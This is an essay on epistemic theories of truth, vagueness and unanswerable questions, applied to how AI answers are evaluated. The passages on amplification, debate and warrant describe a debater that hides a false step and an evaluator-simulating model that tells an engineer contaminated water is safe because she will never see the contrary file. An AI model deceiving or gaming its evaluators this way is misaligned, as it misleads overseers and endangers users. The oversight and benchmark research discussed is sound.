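Peirce raised the problem of lost facts himself, citing forgotten details of history, the lost books of the ancients and "buried secrets". He replied that we have no right to suppose that any clearly meaningful question would stay unanswered if investigation went far enough. He argued that only a few years earlier nobody would have expected to learn what the stars are made of, and that nobody can say what a billion years of science might reveal.

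The stars are a poor comparison for Socrates's sneeze. Their light was still arriving, and astronomers only needed a way to analyse it, whereas the traces of a sneeze decay, so investigators a billion years from now would have less evidence than we do. Peirce's reply gives a reason not to be too confident that a particular fact is lost, but no reason to think that no facts are lost. Printings of the essay also differ in how firmly they state his view. Some call the convergence of opinion a "great law" and others a "great hope", and a hope does not guarantee that every question would get an answer.

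Philosophers who now call a theory "Peircean" usually drop the prediction. On their version, a statement is true if and only if investigators would believe it at the ideal limit of inquiry, which they may never reach. Wright (2000), in *Truth as Sort of Epistemic*, did not know whether Peirce had ever clearly held this view.

### Putnam's ideal conditions

In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam described truth as an idealisation of rational acceptability. He wrote that we speak as if there were ideal conditions for finding things out, and call a statement true if it would be justified under them. He compared these conditions to frictionless surfaces, which physicists reason about but cannot make, and added that we cannot even be certain we have come close enough to the ideal conditions. On this account, truth depends on the possibility of some justification, but not on what anyone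 can justify here and now. He also expected truth to be stable, so that verdicts would converge.

Many readers took Putnam's "ideal" conditions to mean a single perfect position from which somebody could settle every question. In 1990 he denied ever having meant this, because finding out one thing can prevent us from finding out another. For example, investigators who established that nobody will ever verify or falsify a statement could not also decide whether it was true. Putnam now said that the conditions had to suit the statement. To judge whether there is a chair in his study, a person should look while in the study, in good light, with normal eyesight and a clear mind, not drugged or hypnotised. He suggested dropping the word "ideal" and speaking of better and worse situations for judging particular statements.

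In this version the judge can be an ordinary person in the right place, with whatever evidence is available there. For Socrates's sneeze, the judge could be the friend at his bedside, though Putnam's definition leaves open whether a place in 399 BC counts.

### Wright's superassertibility

In his 1992 book *Truth and Objectivity*, Wright proposes superassertibility, a standard that doesn't require an ideal judge. According to the definition quoted in Hoffmann's *Truth, Superassertability, and Conceivability*, a statement is superassertible if we have, or can get, a warrant for it that would survive any scrutiny and any attainable growth or improvement in our information.

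The judges in Wright's definition are investigators who begin with some actual evidence and keep adding to it. Hoffmann gives the example of somebody in 1050 who says that the earth is flat. Educated people at the time knew this was false, but a villager may have had good reason to say it. The villager's statement was warranted but not superassertible, since further information would have removed the warrant.

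Once every trace of the sneeze has gone, no attainable information warrants either "Socrates sneezed" or "Socrates did not sneeze". Neither statement is then superassertible, so neither is true if truth is superassertibility. This fits badly with the equivalence schema, the principle that it is true that Socrates sneezed if and only if he sneezed. *Superassertibility and the Equivalence Schema* argues that Wright fails to prove that superassertibility obeys this principle, which leaves the anti-realist with a dilemma. An anti-realist could count the information available at the bedside as attainable, but superassertibility would then be much closer to Putnam's definition.

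Edwards (1996), in *Anti-realist truth and concepts of superassertibility*, raised a different difficulty, that many tests are fallible even under ideal conditions. Suppose a coin is fair and half of a million tosses land heads. That result would strongly support the statement that the coin is fair, but an unlucky run of further tosses could remove that support. So it is hard to say that any warrant for this true statement would survive every addition to our information.

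### Judges who change what they judge

Suppose Caesar's heart beat steadily as he crossed the Rubicon, but a doctor taking his pulse would have startled him, made his heart skip a beat, and correctly believed that it had. If a statement is true whenever a well-placed judge would believe it, then "Caesar's heart skipped a beat" is true, even though it didn't. Philosophers call this mistake the conditional fallacy. As Wright explains, a statement can be equivalent to the claim that a judge would believe it under certain conditions only if those conditions are guaranteed not to change whether the statement is true.

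Some statements are bound to fail this test, such as "conditions for inquiry will never be ideal". Investigators in ideal conditions would notice that their conditions were ideal, so they would reject the statement. The modern Peircean definition therefore makes it false, which means that conditions will at some time be ideal, and a definition of truth should not guarantee that.

In 1982 the American philosopher Alvin Plantinga used a similar argument to derive something worse, that conditions are ideal already. Let Q be the statement that conditions are ideal. In Wright's simplified version, the argument runs:

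1. Suppose the definition is necessarily correct, so that any statement is true if and only if investigators would believe it if Q held.
2. Suppose also that Q could hold without the investigators believing Q. In that situation Q would be true, but the definition would make it untrue, because Q would hold and they would not believe it.
3. So that situation is impossible, and the investigators believe Q in every situation where Q holds.
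4. It follows that they would believe Q if Q held.
5. By the definition, Q is true, and conditions are ideal now.

Wright pointed out that the same reasoning would prove that an omniscient being exists. Even a realist may agree that the truths are exactly what an omniscient being would believe if there were one, and the proof follows if we let Q be the claim that such a being exists. He concluded that philosophers had misworded the connection between truth and the judge. An omniscient being would believe everything that would be true *if that being existed*, which may differ from what is true now.

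Wright therefore reworded the principle to say that if a statement were appraised in sufficiently good conditions, it would be true if and only if the judge believed it. The new version holds for Caesar even if the doctor startles him, because his heart would have skipped a beat if and only if she thought it had. It also holds for Fitch's statement that something is so and nobody ever knows it, because in good conditions that statement would be neither true nor believed. He called the resulting view moderate internalism.

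The repair makes the principle much less useful for marking answers. It guarantees that the doctor would be right about the crossing she attended, but it does not establish what happened when no doctor was there. To mark an answer about the real crossing, a developer would also have to assume that a doctor's presence would have made no difference. That assumption is reasonable for a friend listening quietly to Socrates asleep, but less so for a doctor holding a general's wrist, while asking Alice what she is thinking will very probably change her thoughts.

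Williamson also suggested to Wright that even the best cyclist may sometimes fall off in perfect conditions, for no reason anyone can give. A judge's senses might fail in the same way. Wright answered that he could state his principle as the claim that good judges would usually be right, which is also all a realist about perception should claim. But if the judge is only usually right, her verdict cannot be what makes each answer correct.

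### What makes a judge ideal

Suppose the friend at the bedside has perfect hearing and never misses anything. If "perfect" means that she hears a sneeze exactly when there is one, the theory amounts to the claim that Socrates sneezed if and only if somebody who could not be wrong about it would say so. Even the most committed realist can accept that. Wright calls conditions defined this way "whatever it takes" conditions, and he agrees that they place no limit on truth.

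He therefore asks for what he calls a constructive specification, one that lists what reliable judging requires without requiring the judge to be right. It should start from our ordinary understanding of how to check a statement, and can add what science discovers about sources of error. Putnam's description of looking for a chair comes close, but "nothing wrong with my eyesight" has to mean something like passing an optician's test rather than being able to see whatever is there.

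Bertrand Russell had made a similar objection to the coherence theory of truth, on which a statement is true if it belongs to a comprehensive and consistent system of statements. The English bishop William Stubbs died of natural causes, but someone could write a long, consistent story in which he was hanged for murder. The theory needs a reason to prefer the real history. The obvious reason is that the history is true, but this relies on the notion the theory is supposed to explain. Wright (1998) developed the objection in *Truth* and concluded that coherence alone cannot account for truths that might have been otherwise.

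An ideal judge would face the same problem if she had only a consistent set of forged documents. The developer could require genuine evidence, and define a genuine letter as one written by its supposed author. That requirement is constructive, but somebody now has to judge who wrote the letter, and even a genuine letter may contain a lie. Each addition to the specification makes error less likely. Wright's view requires that every statement the theory applies to have a specification that makes error impossible or at least rare.

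Realists deny that truth must match what an ideal evaluator would accept. Hoffmann argues that we can conceive of a statement that would be false even though it was warranted in ideal conditions, and of truths that no amount of information would warrant. One of his examples is a statement about the kind and amount of matter in a black hole. Nothing that falls in can come out, so no evidence will reach us. A defender of epistemic theories of truth can reply that such cases seem conceivable only to people who already have the realist's idea of truth. Hoffmann answers that being able to conceive of something is still evidence, though fallible, that it is possible.

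Conceivability is weak evidence here, since the two sides disagree about what they are conceiving. The black hole example is also less clear than it looks, because someone who fell in might examine some of the matter, although she could never tell us what she found. Whether that makes the truth about it attainable depends, as in the bedside example, on whose information counts.

### Why Putnam changed his mind

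In lectures published in 1994, Putnam gave up the view that truth is always tied to possible justification. He discussed Lizzie Borden, whom a Massachusetts jury acquitted in 1893 of murdering her father and stepmother. The statement that she killed them with an axe may well be true, he wrote, even though we may never be able to establish it. If it is true, it is true simply because she killed them.

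His reason was that we can conceive how things were even when we cannot verify them. If understanding the sentence about Borden were only a matter of being able to recognise a verification of it, a truth beyond verification would look mysterious. But on the view Putnam now held, an undetectable truth about the murders requires only a murderer whom nobody can detect, and nobody ever supposed that we can detect every murderer.

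Someone persuaded by Dummett's manifestation argument would not accept this, because Dummett uses the argument to question whether we can conceive of such a thing in the realist's way. Putnam's retraction does not refute the argument, but it gives a simple description of what we seem to understand when we wonder whether Borden was guilty, and the anti-realist then has to explain why that description is wrong.

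Wright thought that Putnam had given up more than he needed to. Borden was very well placed to judge, and so was anyone who saw the murders. On this theory, someone in such a position would be right, but we may not be able to get there ourselves. The theory therefore allows truths that we miss because we live in the wrong place or century, or are not clever enough. It rules out truths that no possible thinker could reach because something always stands between minds and the world.

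Putnam's other example was "there are no intelligent extraterrestrials", which may be impossible to verify even in principle. Wright replied that somebody might know thoroughly how intelligent life arises and how matter is distributed through the universe, and so could assign the statement a well-grounded probability. We may be unable to collect that information because the relevant regions are too far away. He thought the example counts against moderate internalism only if such knowledge is impossible, or if someone who had it could still be wrong through bad luck.

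Bad luck seems a serious possibility. Suppose a theorist knew that intelligent life arises independently around one star in N, and that there were N stars besides ours. For large N, the chance that it arose around none of them is about 37%. Even with all the relevant theory, she would not know whether we were alone. Only a search of all those stars could settle it, and no single observer could be near all of them. A moderate internalist could appeal to a team of observers who pool their reports, but such a judge would be very unlike a person looking for a chair.

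### Amplification and debate

Two 2018 proposals that Christiano helped devise also define a judge who is better than any available evaluator. Both are methods for supervising AI systems on questions too hard for a person to check unaided. In iterated amplification, which Christiano proposed with Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives those to copies of a model, and combines their answers. Developers then train the model to produce the combined answer directly, and repeat the process with the improved model as the person's assistant.

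If the process continued without limit and without training errors, the model would answer as a person would with an unlimited tree of assistants, each with only a short time to think. This tree is the idealised judge. In the first experiments, a simple program took the person's place, and the models learned five kinds of algorithmic task, including finding the shortest path through a network.

Debate, which Geoffrey Irving proposed with Christiano and Amodei, assumes an ordinary judge and ideal speakers. Two models argue for different answers, the judge picks the winner, and the developers reward that model. Suppose the question is whether White can force a win from some position in chess. A judge who knows only the rules cannot tell, but if the debaters play the position out perfectly, one for each side, she only has to look at the final board. The proposal's main theoretical result generalises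 this by showing that, with optimal play, a judge with limited time can settle many questions that she could not settle by checking a written proof.

Irving and his colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. One model argued for the correct digit and another for a wrong one, each by revealing single pixels. The judge was a program that saw six pixels in all. The debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%, although this task is far removed from persuading a person about a difficult question.

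Both schemes meet Wright's demand for a constructive specification, since they specify how to build the judge without stipulating that she must be right. She can therefore be wrong. Every person in the tree may share a mistaken belief, and a judge may misread the last step of a debate. Neither scheme recovers lost facts. The people in the tree have the same documents about Socrates as one historian, and even perfect debaters cannot point to evidence of a sneeze that left none. In this respect the judges resemble investigators who start from today's evidence rather than Putnam's observer in the right place.

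Real debaters also do not play optimally. Researchers later found that a dishonest debater could break a false claim into so many steps that its opponent could not find the faulty one, even when the opponent knew the conclusion was wrong. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a form of debate in which one model breaks a claim into smaller claims and the other assigns each one a probability, so it can express doubt without finding the error. They proved that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent, provided that the conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in those probabilities.

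In evaluation-conditioned training, the 2026 method that varies the quality of oversight, the ideal evaluator is whatever the model has learned to extrapolate from the actual evaluators. The developers can therefore explain how to carry out the training but not how to build the ideal evaluator.

Christiano's main reason for doubting amplification and debate, which he gave in 2020, is that a model may already have knowledge that nobody could set out in steps. A programmer may feel sure that a piece of code will be hard to maintain, with no better argument than that such feelings have usually been right. A model trained on a great deal of data may have many such intuitions. A tree of people reasoning step by step would never produce them, so a model trained to imitate the tree would never report them.

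He therefore thought it implausible that either scheme would be enough on its own. He still considered amplification by far the best concrete strategy available, and thought no other approach did better on this problem. His 2026 plan for ARC does not try to strengthen the judge.

In the code example, the truth and the ideal judge's verdict can differ even though no fact has been lost. If the model's intuition is right, the code will cause trouble that everyone will be able to see. But the tree might have rejected the prediction, or declined to endorse it, because nobody in it could find an argument for it. An anti-realist would agree that the tree had missed a truth.

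### Warrant and acceptance

Anti-realists also have to distinguish truth from the evidence people have at a given time. Wright (2001), in *Minimalism, Deflationism, Pragmatism, Pluralism*, argued for this from the rule that "not P" is true if and only if "P" is not true. Suppose nobody has inspected a seal, so nothing warrants saying either that it is cracked or that it is not. If "true" meant "warranted now", it would not be true that the seal was cracked, so by the rule it would be true that this seal, like every other uninspected seal, was not cracked.

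Wright calls a state of information neutral if it supports neither a statement nor its negation, and he points out that most subjects allow such states. The argument doesn't require belief in undetectable facts, because it relies only on the equivalence schema and the assumption that if a statement can be true, its negation can be too. For an ordinary seal, the anti-realist can say that truth is what further inspection would show. But if every trace is lost, as with Socrates, the same rule causes trouble for superassertibility too.

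An evaluator's acceptance can differ from truth in more ways than warrant can. She may accept an answer without warrant because she likes its tone, or reject an answer that her own evidence supports. She may also do everything properly and still be wrong. Suppose an engineer asks a model whether a town's water is safe to drink. She has a careful laboratory report that found no lead, so she is warranted in accepting "yes". But a file she has not seen records that the laboratory mixed up two bottles and that the town's sample contained a lot of lead.

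She would lose her warrant for believing that the water is safe if she read the file, so that claim is not true by Peirce's, Putnam's or Wright's definition. If the model has read both documents, an honest reporter will tell her about the bottles, but an evaluator-simulator such as Christiano's BAD will say "yes" if it predicts that she will never see the file. The evidence against that answer is in the file, so an anti-realist has the same reason as a realist to mark it wrong.

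An anti-realist developer therefore cannot make her evaluator's approval the target. She also cannot use the ideal verdict as a training signal, because nobody can obtain it. A warrant that has survived a thousand checks may fail the next one, and Putnam conceded that we could never be certain of having come close enough to ideal conditions. Like a realist, she has to train on verdicts that are only evidence of what she is aiming at. Both should pay for a second laboratory test and want the model to mention the bottles. Their disagreement affects the marking only when no further evidence could help, as with the sneeze.

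## Telling an unknowable answer from no answer

Realists and anti-realists disagree about Socrates's sneeze, but both think they understand the question. An evaluator who cannot check an answer may be facing a question that has no answer. She has no evidence for "yes" or "no" whether the answer is unknowable or doesn't exist, but the two cases call for different replies. If the evidence is lost, a model should say that nobody knows. For the question about the novelist's heroine and her brother, that reply would wrongly suggest that there is something to know.

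### Where missing answers come from

Vague words are the most common source of questions with no answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example of a two-headed man who loses one head. Someone could know everything about his injuries and still be unable to say whether he was decapitated. The entry separates relative borderline cases, which a particular method cannot settle, from absolute ones, which no possible method can settle. A mother who can't tell by looking whether her son is obese can calculate his body mass index, which may settle the question. If no method could, the word "obese" is probably too vague to give an answer. People sometimes wrongly assume that a question has no answer. "Where does a snake's tail begin?" may sound like such a question, but an anatomist can find the place by tracing down from the rib cage.

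Other questions take something false for granted. "Has Alice stopped smoking?" assumes that she once smoked. Some philosophers hold that if she never did, neither "she has stopped" nor "she has not stopped" is true. Others, following Bertrand Russell's treatment of similar sentences, would call "she has stopped" false, because it includes the false claim that she once smoked. Fine (1975) observed in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* that a decision about language can close the gap left by a vague word, by extending the word's meaning without changing it. For example, we could decide that every shade up to the midpoint between red and orange counts as red. But no decision about the word "stopped" could make it true that Alice once smoked.

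A question may also leave out something that its answer depends on. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner whose vet has prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram for her dog, and who asks how much to give without mentioning the dog's weight. There is a correct dose, and a model can find it by asking her what the dog weighs.

The hardest cases come from mathematics. In the nineteenth century Georg Cantor proved that there are more real numbers, the numbers that mark all the points on a line, than whole numbers, although there are infinitely many of both. His continuum hypothesis states that no collection has a size in between. Most mathematicians work from a standard list of axioms about sets. If those axioms are consistent, they can neither refute the hypothesis, as Kurt Gödel showed in 1938, nor prove it, as Paul Cohen showed in 1963.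 Gödel described a universe of sets in which the axioms and the hypothesis both hold, and Cohen found a way to build one in which the axioms hold but the hypothesis fails.

A statement that the axioms leave open may still have an answer. If somebody showed that the axioms can neither prove nor refute Goldbach's conjecture, the conjecture would have to be true, because a calculation could confirm any counterexample and so refute the conjecture from the axioms. This does not conflict with the intuitionist's rule about unprovable statements, which covers every possible proof, not only proofs from one list of axioms. The argument about Goldbach's conjecture does not work for the continuum hypothesis, because no finite calculation could expose a counterexample.

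Philosophers and mathematicians disagree about whether the continuum hypothesis has a truth value. Gödel thought it did and expected mathematicians to find new axioms that would settle it. He was a platonist. *Intuitionism and the Sorites Paradox* (Wright 2019) describes platonism as the conviction that mathematics explores an abstract realm which makes its statements true or false, whatever humans can prove. Joel David Hamkins holds that there are many universes of sets, all equally real, and that we answer the question by understanding how the hypothesis behaves in each. Solomon Feferman argued that the idea of an arbitrary set of real numbers is too unclear for the hypothesis to be a definite problem.

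Platonists and pluralists disagree mainly about whether the word "set" refers to a single structure. Everything we have written down about sets is true of several structures, so platonists have to explain how our use of the word could single one out. Pluralists have to explain why whole numbers are different, if they are. Any consistent list of axioms for arithmetic that a computer could check also leaves some statements that it can neither prove nor disprove, yet few mathematicians conclude that there are several equally good series of whole numbers.

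Finally, a question may have no answer yet because the outcome is still undetermined. A radium atom has about a one in 840,000 chance of decaying tomorrow, and on the usual understanding of quantum mechanics, nothing about the atom today determines whether it will. Some philosophers conclude that "it will decay tomorrow" is not yet true or false. Their opponents answer that if it does decay, anyone who predicted this today was right. This is a truth-value link, like the one that makes "it rained yesterday" true tomorrow if it rains today. Physicists also disagree about whether the outcome is undetermined, because on some interpretations of quantum mechanics the atom's present state fixes when it will decay. Whoever is right, the question will have an ordinary answer by the end of tomorrow.

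### Is there a last day of childhood?

A one-day-old person is a child. If someone is a child at n days old, she is still a child at n + 1 days old. These two premises imply that a person of 36,500 days, almost a hundred years, is a child. This is a version of the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap. The obvious response is to reject the second premise, but in classical logic that means accepting that, for some number n, a person is a child at n days old and not at n + 1.

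Wright's *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness* (1994) describes the usual picture, on which a vague concept has a blurred boundary, like a shadow on a wall. Epistemicists reject this picture and hold that there is a last day of childhood, but we cannot know which day it is. On this view, which Timothy Williamson defended at length in 1994, vague statements are either true or false, just as precise ones are.

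Williamson explains our ignorance by margins for error. Someone who judges by eye that a tree is over ten metres tall may know this if the tree is twenty metres tall. If it is ten metres and one centimetre tall, she is right only by luck, because she can't distinguish it by eye from a tree just under ten metres. He thinks our knowledge of our own words is limited in a similar way. The boundary of "child" depends on how many speakers use the word, in ways too complex for us to calculate. If they had used it slightly differently, the boundary would have fallen on another day, but we would have made the same judgements.

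He concludes that if somebody knows that a person of n days is a child, then a person of n + 1 days is a child too. Suppose that the last day of childhood is day 5,000. If anyone knew that a person of 5,000 days was a child, a person of 5,001 days would also be a child, which is false. So nobody knows that a person of 5,000 days is a child, although it is true. With a more realistic margin of 100 days, nobody knows, for any age from 4,901 to 5,000 days, that a person of that age is a child. The principle resembles the second premise of the paradox, but it does not lead to the same absurd conclusion. It shows that a person of n + 1 days is a child, but not that anybody knows this, so we cannot apply it again to reach day n + 2.

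Critics have attacked Williamson's explanation of our ignorance as well as the sharp boundary. Mahtani (2008), in *Williamson on inexact knowledge*, found cases of inexact knowledge where his argument for margins fails because the quantity has the same value in every nearby situation. Machina and Deutsch (2002), in *Vagueness, Ignorance, and Margins for Error*, argued that some forms of vagueness do not fit his model. They added that physicists postulate a kind of inexactness that nobody can remove, which they do not commonly interpret as ignorance. Roy Sorensen accepts sharp boundaries but thinks we cannot know them because nothing makes a borderline statement true or false. In *Knowledge within the margin for error* (2007), Williamson replied that Sorensen had misidentified the margin principles that matter.

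Another objection is that we don't treat the boundary as something hidden. Hartry Field denies that a rational man can fear that he has just passed the threshold of old age. Epistemicists reply with a series of bets. Suppose a man bets on each birthday that he did not become old that year. He eventually becomes old, so he must lose one of the bets, even if nobody can say which. This persuades only someone who already thinks each bet has a winner, since anyone who doubts the boundary can say that the bets around the age of sixty should be called off.

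### Sharpening a vague word

Fine illustrates the opposing view, supervaluationism, with an invented word. Suppose we say only that a number is "nice" if it is greater than 15 and not nice if it is less than 13. No research will find out whether 14 is nice, because the definition leaves 13, 14 and 15 open. He contrasts this with a complete definition, on which a number is nice if and only if it is greater than 15. Whether there are infinitely many nice twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 17 and 19) may then be impossible to decide, but it is not vague. A question that contains a vague word can also have a definite answer. This one would have the same answer under the incomplete definition, because three numbers cannot change whether there are infinitely many.

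He generalises the idea by considering every admissible way of making a vague word completely precise. These sharpenings, or "precisifications", must respect the clear cases. A statement is true if it is true on every sharpening, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. For example, a blob may be on the border between pink and red and also be borderline small. "The blob is pink and small" is neither true nor false, because it is true on some sharpenings and false on others. "The blob is pink and red" is false, because any sharpening that makes the blob pink makes it not red. A simple system with a third value, "indefinite", would assign both sentences the same value, because each joins two indefinite parts.

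Wright's earlier proposal about completing a theory in different ways uses the same device and also preserves "P or not-P". But it makes "there is a last day of childhood" true as well, since every sharpening has one, although no day is the last on all of them. Supervaluationists usually add that they do not mean that there really is a sharp threshold, and critics ask what else the sentence could mean. Williamson also argued that the view conflicts with the equivalence schema. "P or not-P" holds even for a borderline case, so by the schema either "P" or "not-P" is true, and there is no gap. A supervaluationist has to give up the schema or distinguish truth from truth on every sharpening.

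The range of admissible sharpenings is also vague. Setting the end of childhood at thirteen seems acceptable and at forty does not, but nobody can say exactly where the acceptable ages stop. Fine has since become dissatisfied with the account and proposed another, on which the indeterminacy belongs to a range of cases together and never to a single case.

### Wright's quandary

Wright (2001), in *On Being in a Quandary*, denies both that we have grounds for believing in a hidden boundary and that borderline cases have a third status between true and false. People looking at a shade midway between red and orange usually hesitate between "red" and "not red", or disagree about which applies, rather than recognise a third condition. Nobody knows how to settle the question.

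He calls such a situation a quandary. We do not know the answer or how we might find it. We can give no reason to think that there is a way to find it, or even that knowing it is possible, but we also do not know that it is *impossible*. We are therefore not entitled to either verdict, or to say that a person who tentatively calls the shade red has made a mistake.

Wright stops there because he thinks that if a surface in plain view is red, somebody looking at it in good conditions could know that it is. If we also knew that nobody could ever tell whether the shade was red, it would follow that the shade was neither red nor not red, which is the kind of contradiction the intuitionist faced over the number of dinosaurs. Wright avoids it for colours by not claiming to know that borderline cases cannot be settled. He responds similarly to the sorites paradox. We can refute the claim that childhood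 has no last day, because it implies that a hundred-year-old is a child, but without double negation elimination we cannot infer that childhood has a last day.

This takes a lot of restraint, because most people feel sure that nobody will ever discover the last day of childhood. In *Rosenkranz on Quandary, Vagueness and Intuitionism*, Wright (2003) conceded that the philosopher Sven Rosenkranz "scores some hits" and modified the argument. Greenough's *On what it is to be in a quandary* proposes a version that drops the claim that a verdict on a borderline case may, for all we know, be knowledge.

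Wright's account describes our ignorance but doesn't explain its source. He counts some unsolved but precise mathematical statements as quandaries too, so an evaluator can't tell whether a question has an answer just from knowing that it presents a quandary. The accounts also differ on how she should mark answers to "Is this shade red?" On the epistemicist's view, one of "yes" and "no" is correct, though she cannot know which. A supervaluationist would mark both as incorrect and accept "there is no answer". On Wright's view, she should not mark "yes" or "no" as wrong, and "there is no answer" claims more than anybody knows.

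### Four tests

Without first choosing an account of vagueness, an evaluator can try to separate questions with unknowable answers from questions with no answer. The tests below can help, but each can mislead, and none is neutral on epistemicism.

She can ask whether a complete record of the world that never uses the disputed word would settle the question. A record of every movement of Caesar's heart would settle whether it skipped a beat, but a record of a shade's wavelengths, and of how it looks to everybody, does not seem to settle whether it is red. This description test depends on what "settle" means. Epistemicists such as Williamson think that the shade's properties and our use of "red" together fix the answer, so in that sense the record does settle it. If "settle" means that somebody could work out the answer from the record, the test counts against Goldbach's conjecture having an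 answer, since no list of physical facts would help anyone prove it.

She can also ask whether anyone can say what evidence would have settled the question, as a finger on Caesar's pulse would have. If someone can, that is a good sign that there is an answer, as long as the evidence would have revealed a fact and not created one. Another sentence from the novelist would create the heroine's brother, and facing danger might have made Jones brave. Failing to name any evidence shows much less. Fitch's statement about an odd number of dinosaurs may be true, at least for a realist, though nobody could have conclusive evidence for it. Epistemicists say the same of borderline cases, so anyone who infers from the lack of possible evidence that there is no answer has assumed that epistemicism is wrong.

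Under the sharpening test, which comes from Fine's account, a question has no answer if its answer changes between equally good ways of making its words precise. This gives an awkward result for whether the number of dinosaurs was odd or even, because equally good definitions of "dinosaur" give different totals, some odd and some even. On Fine's view, the question as it stands has no answer, though "the number was odd or even" is still true. It gets an unknown answer only when somebody supplies a definition precise enough to classify every animal that ever lived. The epistemicist replies that only one sharpening matches what "dinosaur" already means, so treating several as equally good assumes what she denies. The test also fails to detect gaps that don't come from unclear words. In the question about the heroine, "brother" is perfectly clear, but the story leaves the answer open.

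The last test is whether fully informed people would still disagree. In *Intuitionism, Realism, Relativism and Rhubarb*, Wright (2006) imagines that Williamson finds stewed rhubarb delicious and that he himself does not. Neither seems to have missed anything. If they disagreed about whether the snails that people eat in France also live in Scotland, we would expect one of them to be wrong. But "fully informed" is hard to define. If it includes knowing the answer, fully informed people agree automatically. If it doesn't, people agree both when the answer is unknowable and when there is none. Two historians who know that all trace of Socrates's sneeze has gone will agree that they don't know, and two readers of the novel will agree that it doesn't mention a brother.

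An endless disagreement can also be about a hidden fact. Wright describes a "rampant realist" who treats "delicious" as an epistemicist treats "red", as a word for a definite property that we imperfectly understand. On this view, either Wright or Williamson is wrong about whether rhubarb is delicious. Wright thinks this may be harder to defend than epistemicism about colour, because anyone who understands "red" must apply it to certain shades, but someone can understand "delicious" without applying it to any particular taste.

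| Question | Would a full description of everything else settle it? | What evidence would have settled it? | Does sharpening the words change the answer? | Would informed people still disagree? | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did Caesar's heart skip a beat as he crossed the Rubicon? | Yes | A finger on his pulse | Only if it skipped just as he entered or left the water | No | There is an answer, and the evidence is lost |
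| Was the number of dinosaurs odd? | Only after someone defines "dinosaur" | A complete count | Yes | Only about the definition | No answer as it stands, and an unknown one after a sharp definition |
| Was Jones, who never faced danger, brave? | Disputed | His conduct in danger, unless danger would have changed him | Perhaps | Perhaps | Unclear |
| Is a shade midway between red and orange red? | Not in a way anyone could work out | None | Yes | Often | No answer, unless epistemicists are right |
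| Does the novelist's heroine have a brother? | No | None, since a new sentence would create the answer | No | No, they agree that the novel leaves it open | No answer |
| Is the continuum hypothesis true? | Not the accepted axioms | A convincing new axiom, if there is one | Yes, if several notions of "set" are equally good | They do so far | Disputed |
| Will this radium atom decay tomorrow? | Not today's facts, on the usual physics | Watching it tomorrow | No | Not after tomorrow | An answer tomorrow, and perhaps none today |
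| Is stewed rhubarb delicious? | Only for a particular person | None | It changes with whose taste counts | Yes | No single answer, unless rampant realists are right |

The sharpening and disagreement tests give the same result for the heroine as for Caesar, so using only those two would be misleading. The description and evidence tests separate the cases. For the continuum hypothesis, every test depends on whether "set" picks out one structure, so the tests only restate the dispute. A careful model's answer would include what Gödel and Cohen proved and the fact that experts disagree about whether anything remains to be found.

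### Benchmarks of unanswerable questions

AI researchers test whether models notice that they should not answer a question. Kirichenko and colleagues, at Meta, reviewed 82 existing datasets and kept 17. They added three of their own by deleting the background information from problems in mathematics and science. The resulting benchmark, AbstentionBench, has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, mixed with answerable ones so that a model cannot do well by refusing everything. It sorts the unanswerable ones into six groups:

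- questions with no known answer
- questions with a false premise
- questions whose answer depends on personal viewpoint
- questions about a context that lacks a key detail
- questions that leave the asker's intention unclear
- questions whose answer may have changed since training

By their definition, a model abstains if it doesn't answer directly, whether by saying "I don't know", expressing uncertainty or pointing out what is wrong with the question. A smaller language model classified each response as an abstention or not, and was 88% accurate on a sample that people had labelled. The main score, recall, is the share of unanswerable questions on which the tested model abstained.

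Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Recall, the share of cases calling for abstention in which a model abstained, was nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers and close to zero on a set of medical questions. Versions of Meta's Llama model with 8 billion and 405 billion weights abstained about equally often. Two models given extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less, on average, than the models they were built from. They often invented the missing information, and they gave definite answers even when there were doubts in their reasoning. Instructions on when to abstain improved the results. Much stronger models have since replaced all of these, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems.

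Later studies have found related failures. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests models with questions about things that do not exist, and finds that their behaviour on these questions is a good predictor of how they handle rare but real concepts. Citing earlier work, it reports that the failure to abstain persists across model sizes and families.

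These benchmarks show little about whether a model can tell a question whose answer is unknown from one that has no answer. AbstentionBench's "answer unknown" group contains questions without a documented, commonly agreed answer, which covers Caesar's heartbeat, the continuum hypothesis and the heroine's brother. Its other groups separate false premises and matters of taste from unknown answers, but "I don't know" earns the same credit in all six groups. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026), which used a sample of 8,220 prompts from the benchmark, 3,678 of them unanswerable, notes that the questions are labeled only as answerable or unanswerable. The method it tests trains a model to abstain with the fixed phrase "I don't know", so an abstaining model gives the same response to a question about a lost fact as to a question with no answer.

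Grading instructions can blur the difference further. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026), the grader lets a model respond to a subjective question by saying either that it has no single objective answer or that the answer is not known, so a model that said nobody knows whether rhubarb is delicious would pass. The grader in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) treats unknown answers like those the model merely doesn't know, which puts Caesar's heartbeat in the same class as a fact anyone could look up in a library. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) describes an older benchmark, SelfAware (2023), as mixing speculative questions, subjective questions and questions without a scientific consensus.

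*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) used SelfAware to compare correct answers, wrong answers to answerable questions, and attempts to answer unanswerable ones. The models were more confident in their correct answers than in the rest, but their confidence barely separated the wrong answers from the attempts at unanswerable questions. A developer who makes a model abstain whenever its confidence is low will therefore not learn whether it avoided a wrong answer or an unanswerable question. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) examines why a particular model cannot answer, and separates uncertainty in the data from uncertainty in the model. Caesar's heartbeat fits neither category well, because nothing is wrong with the question and a better model would not know the answer either. *Load-Bearing Context* deletes one example from each of a set of solvable language puzzles, so every unanswerable puzzle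 has a solvable version and the experimenters know exactly what is missing.

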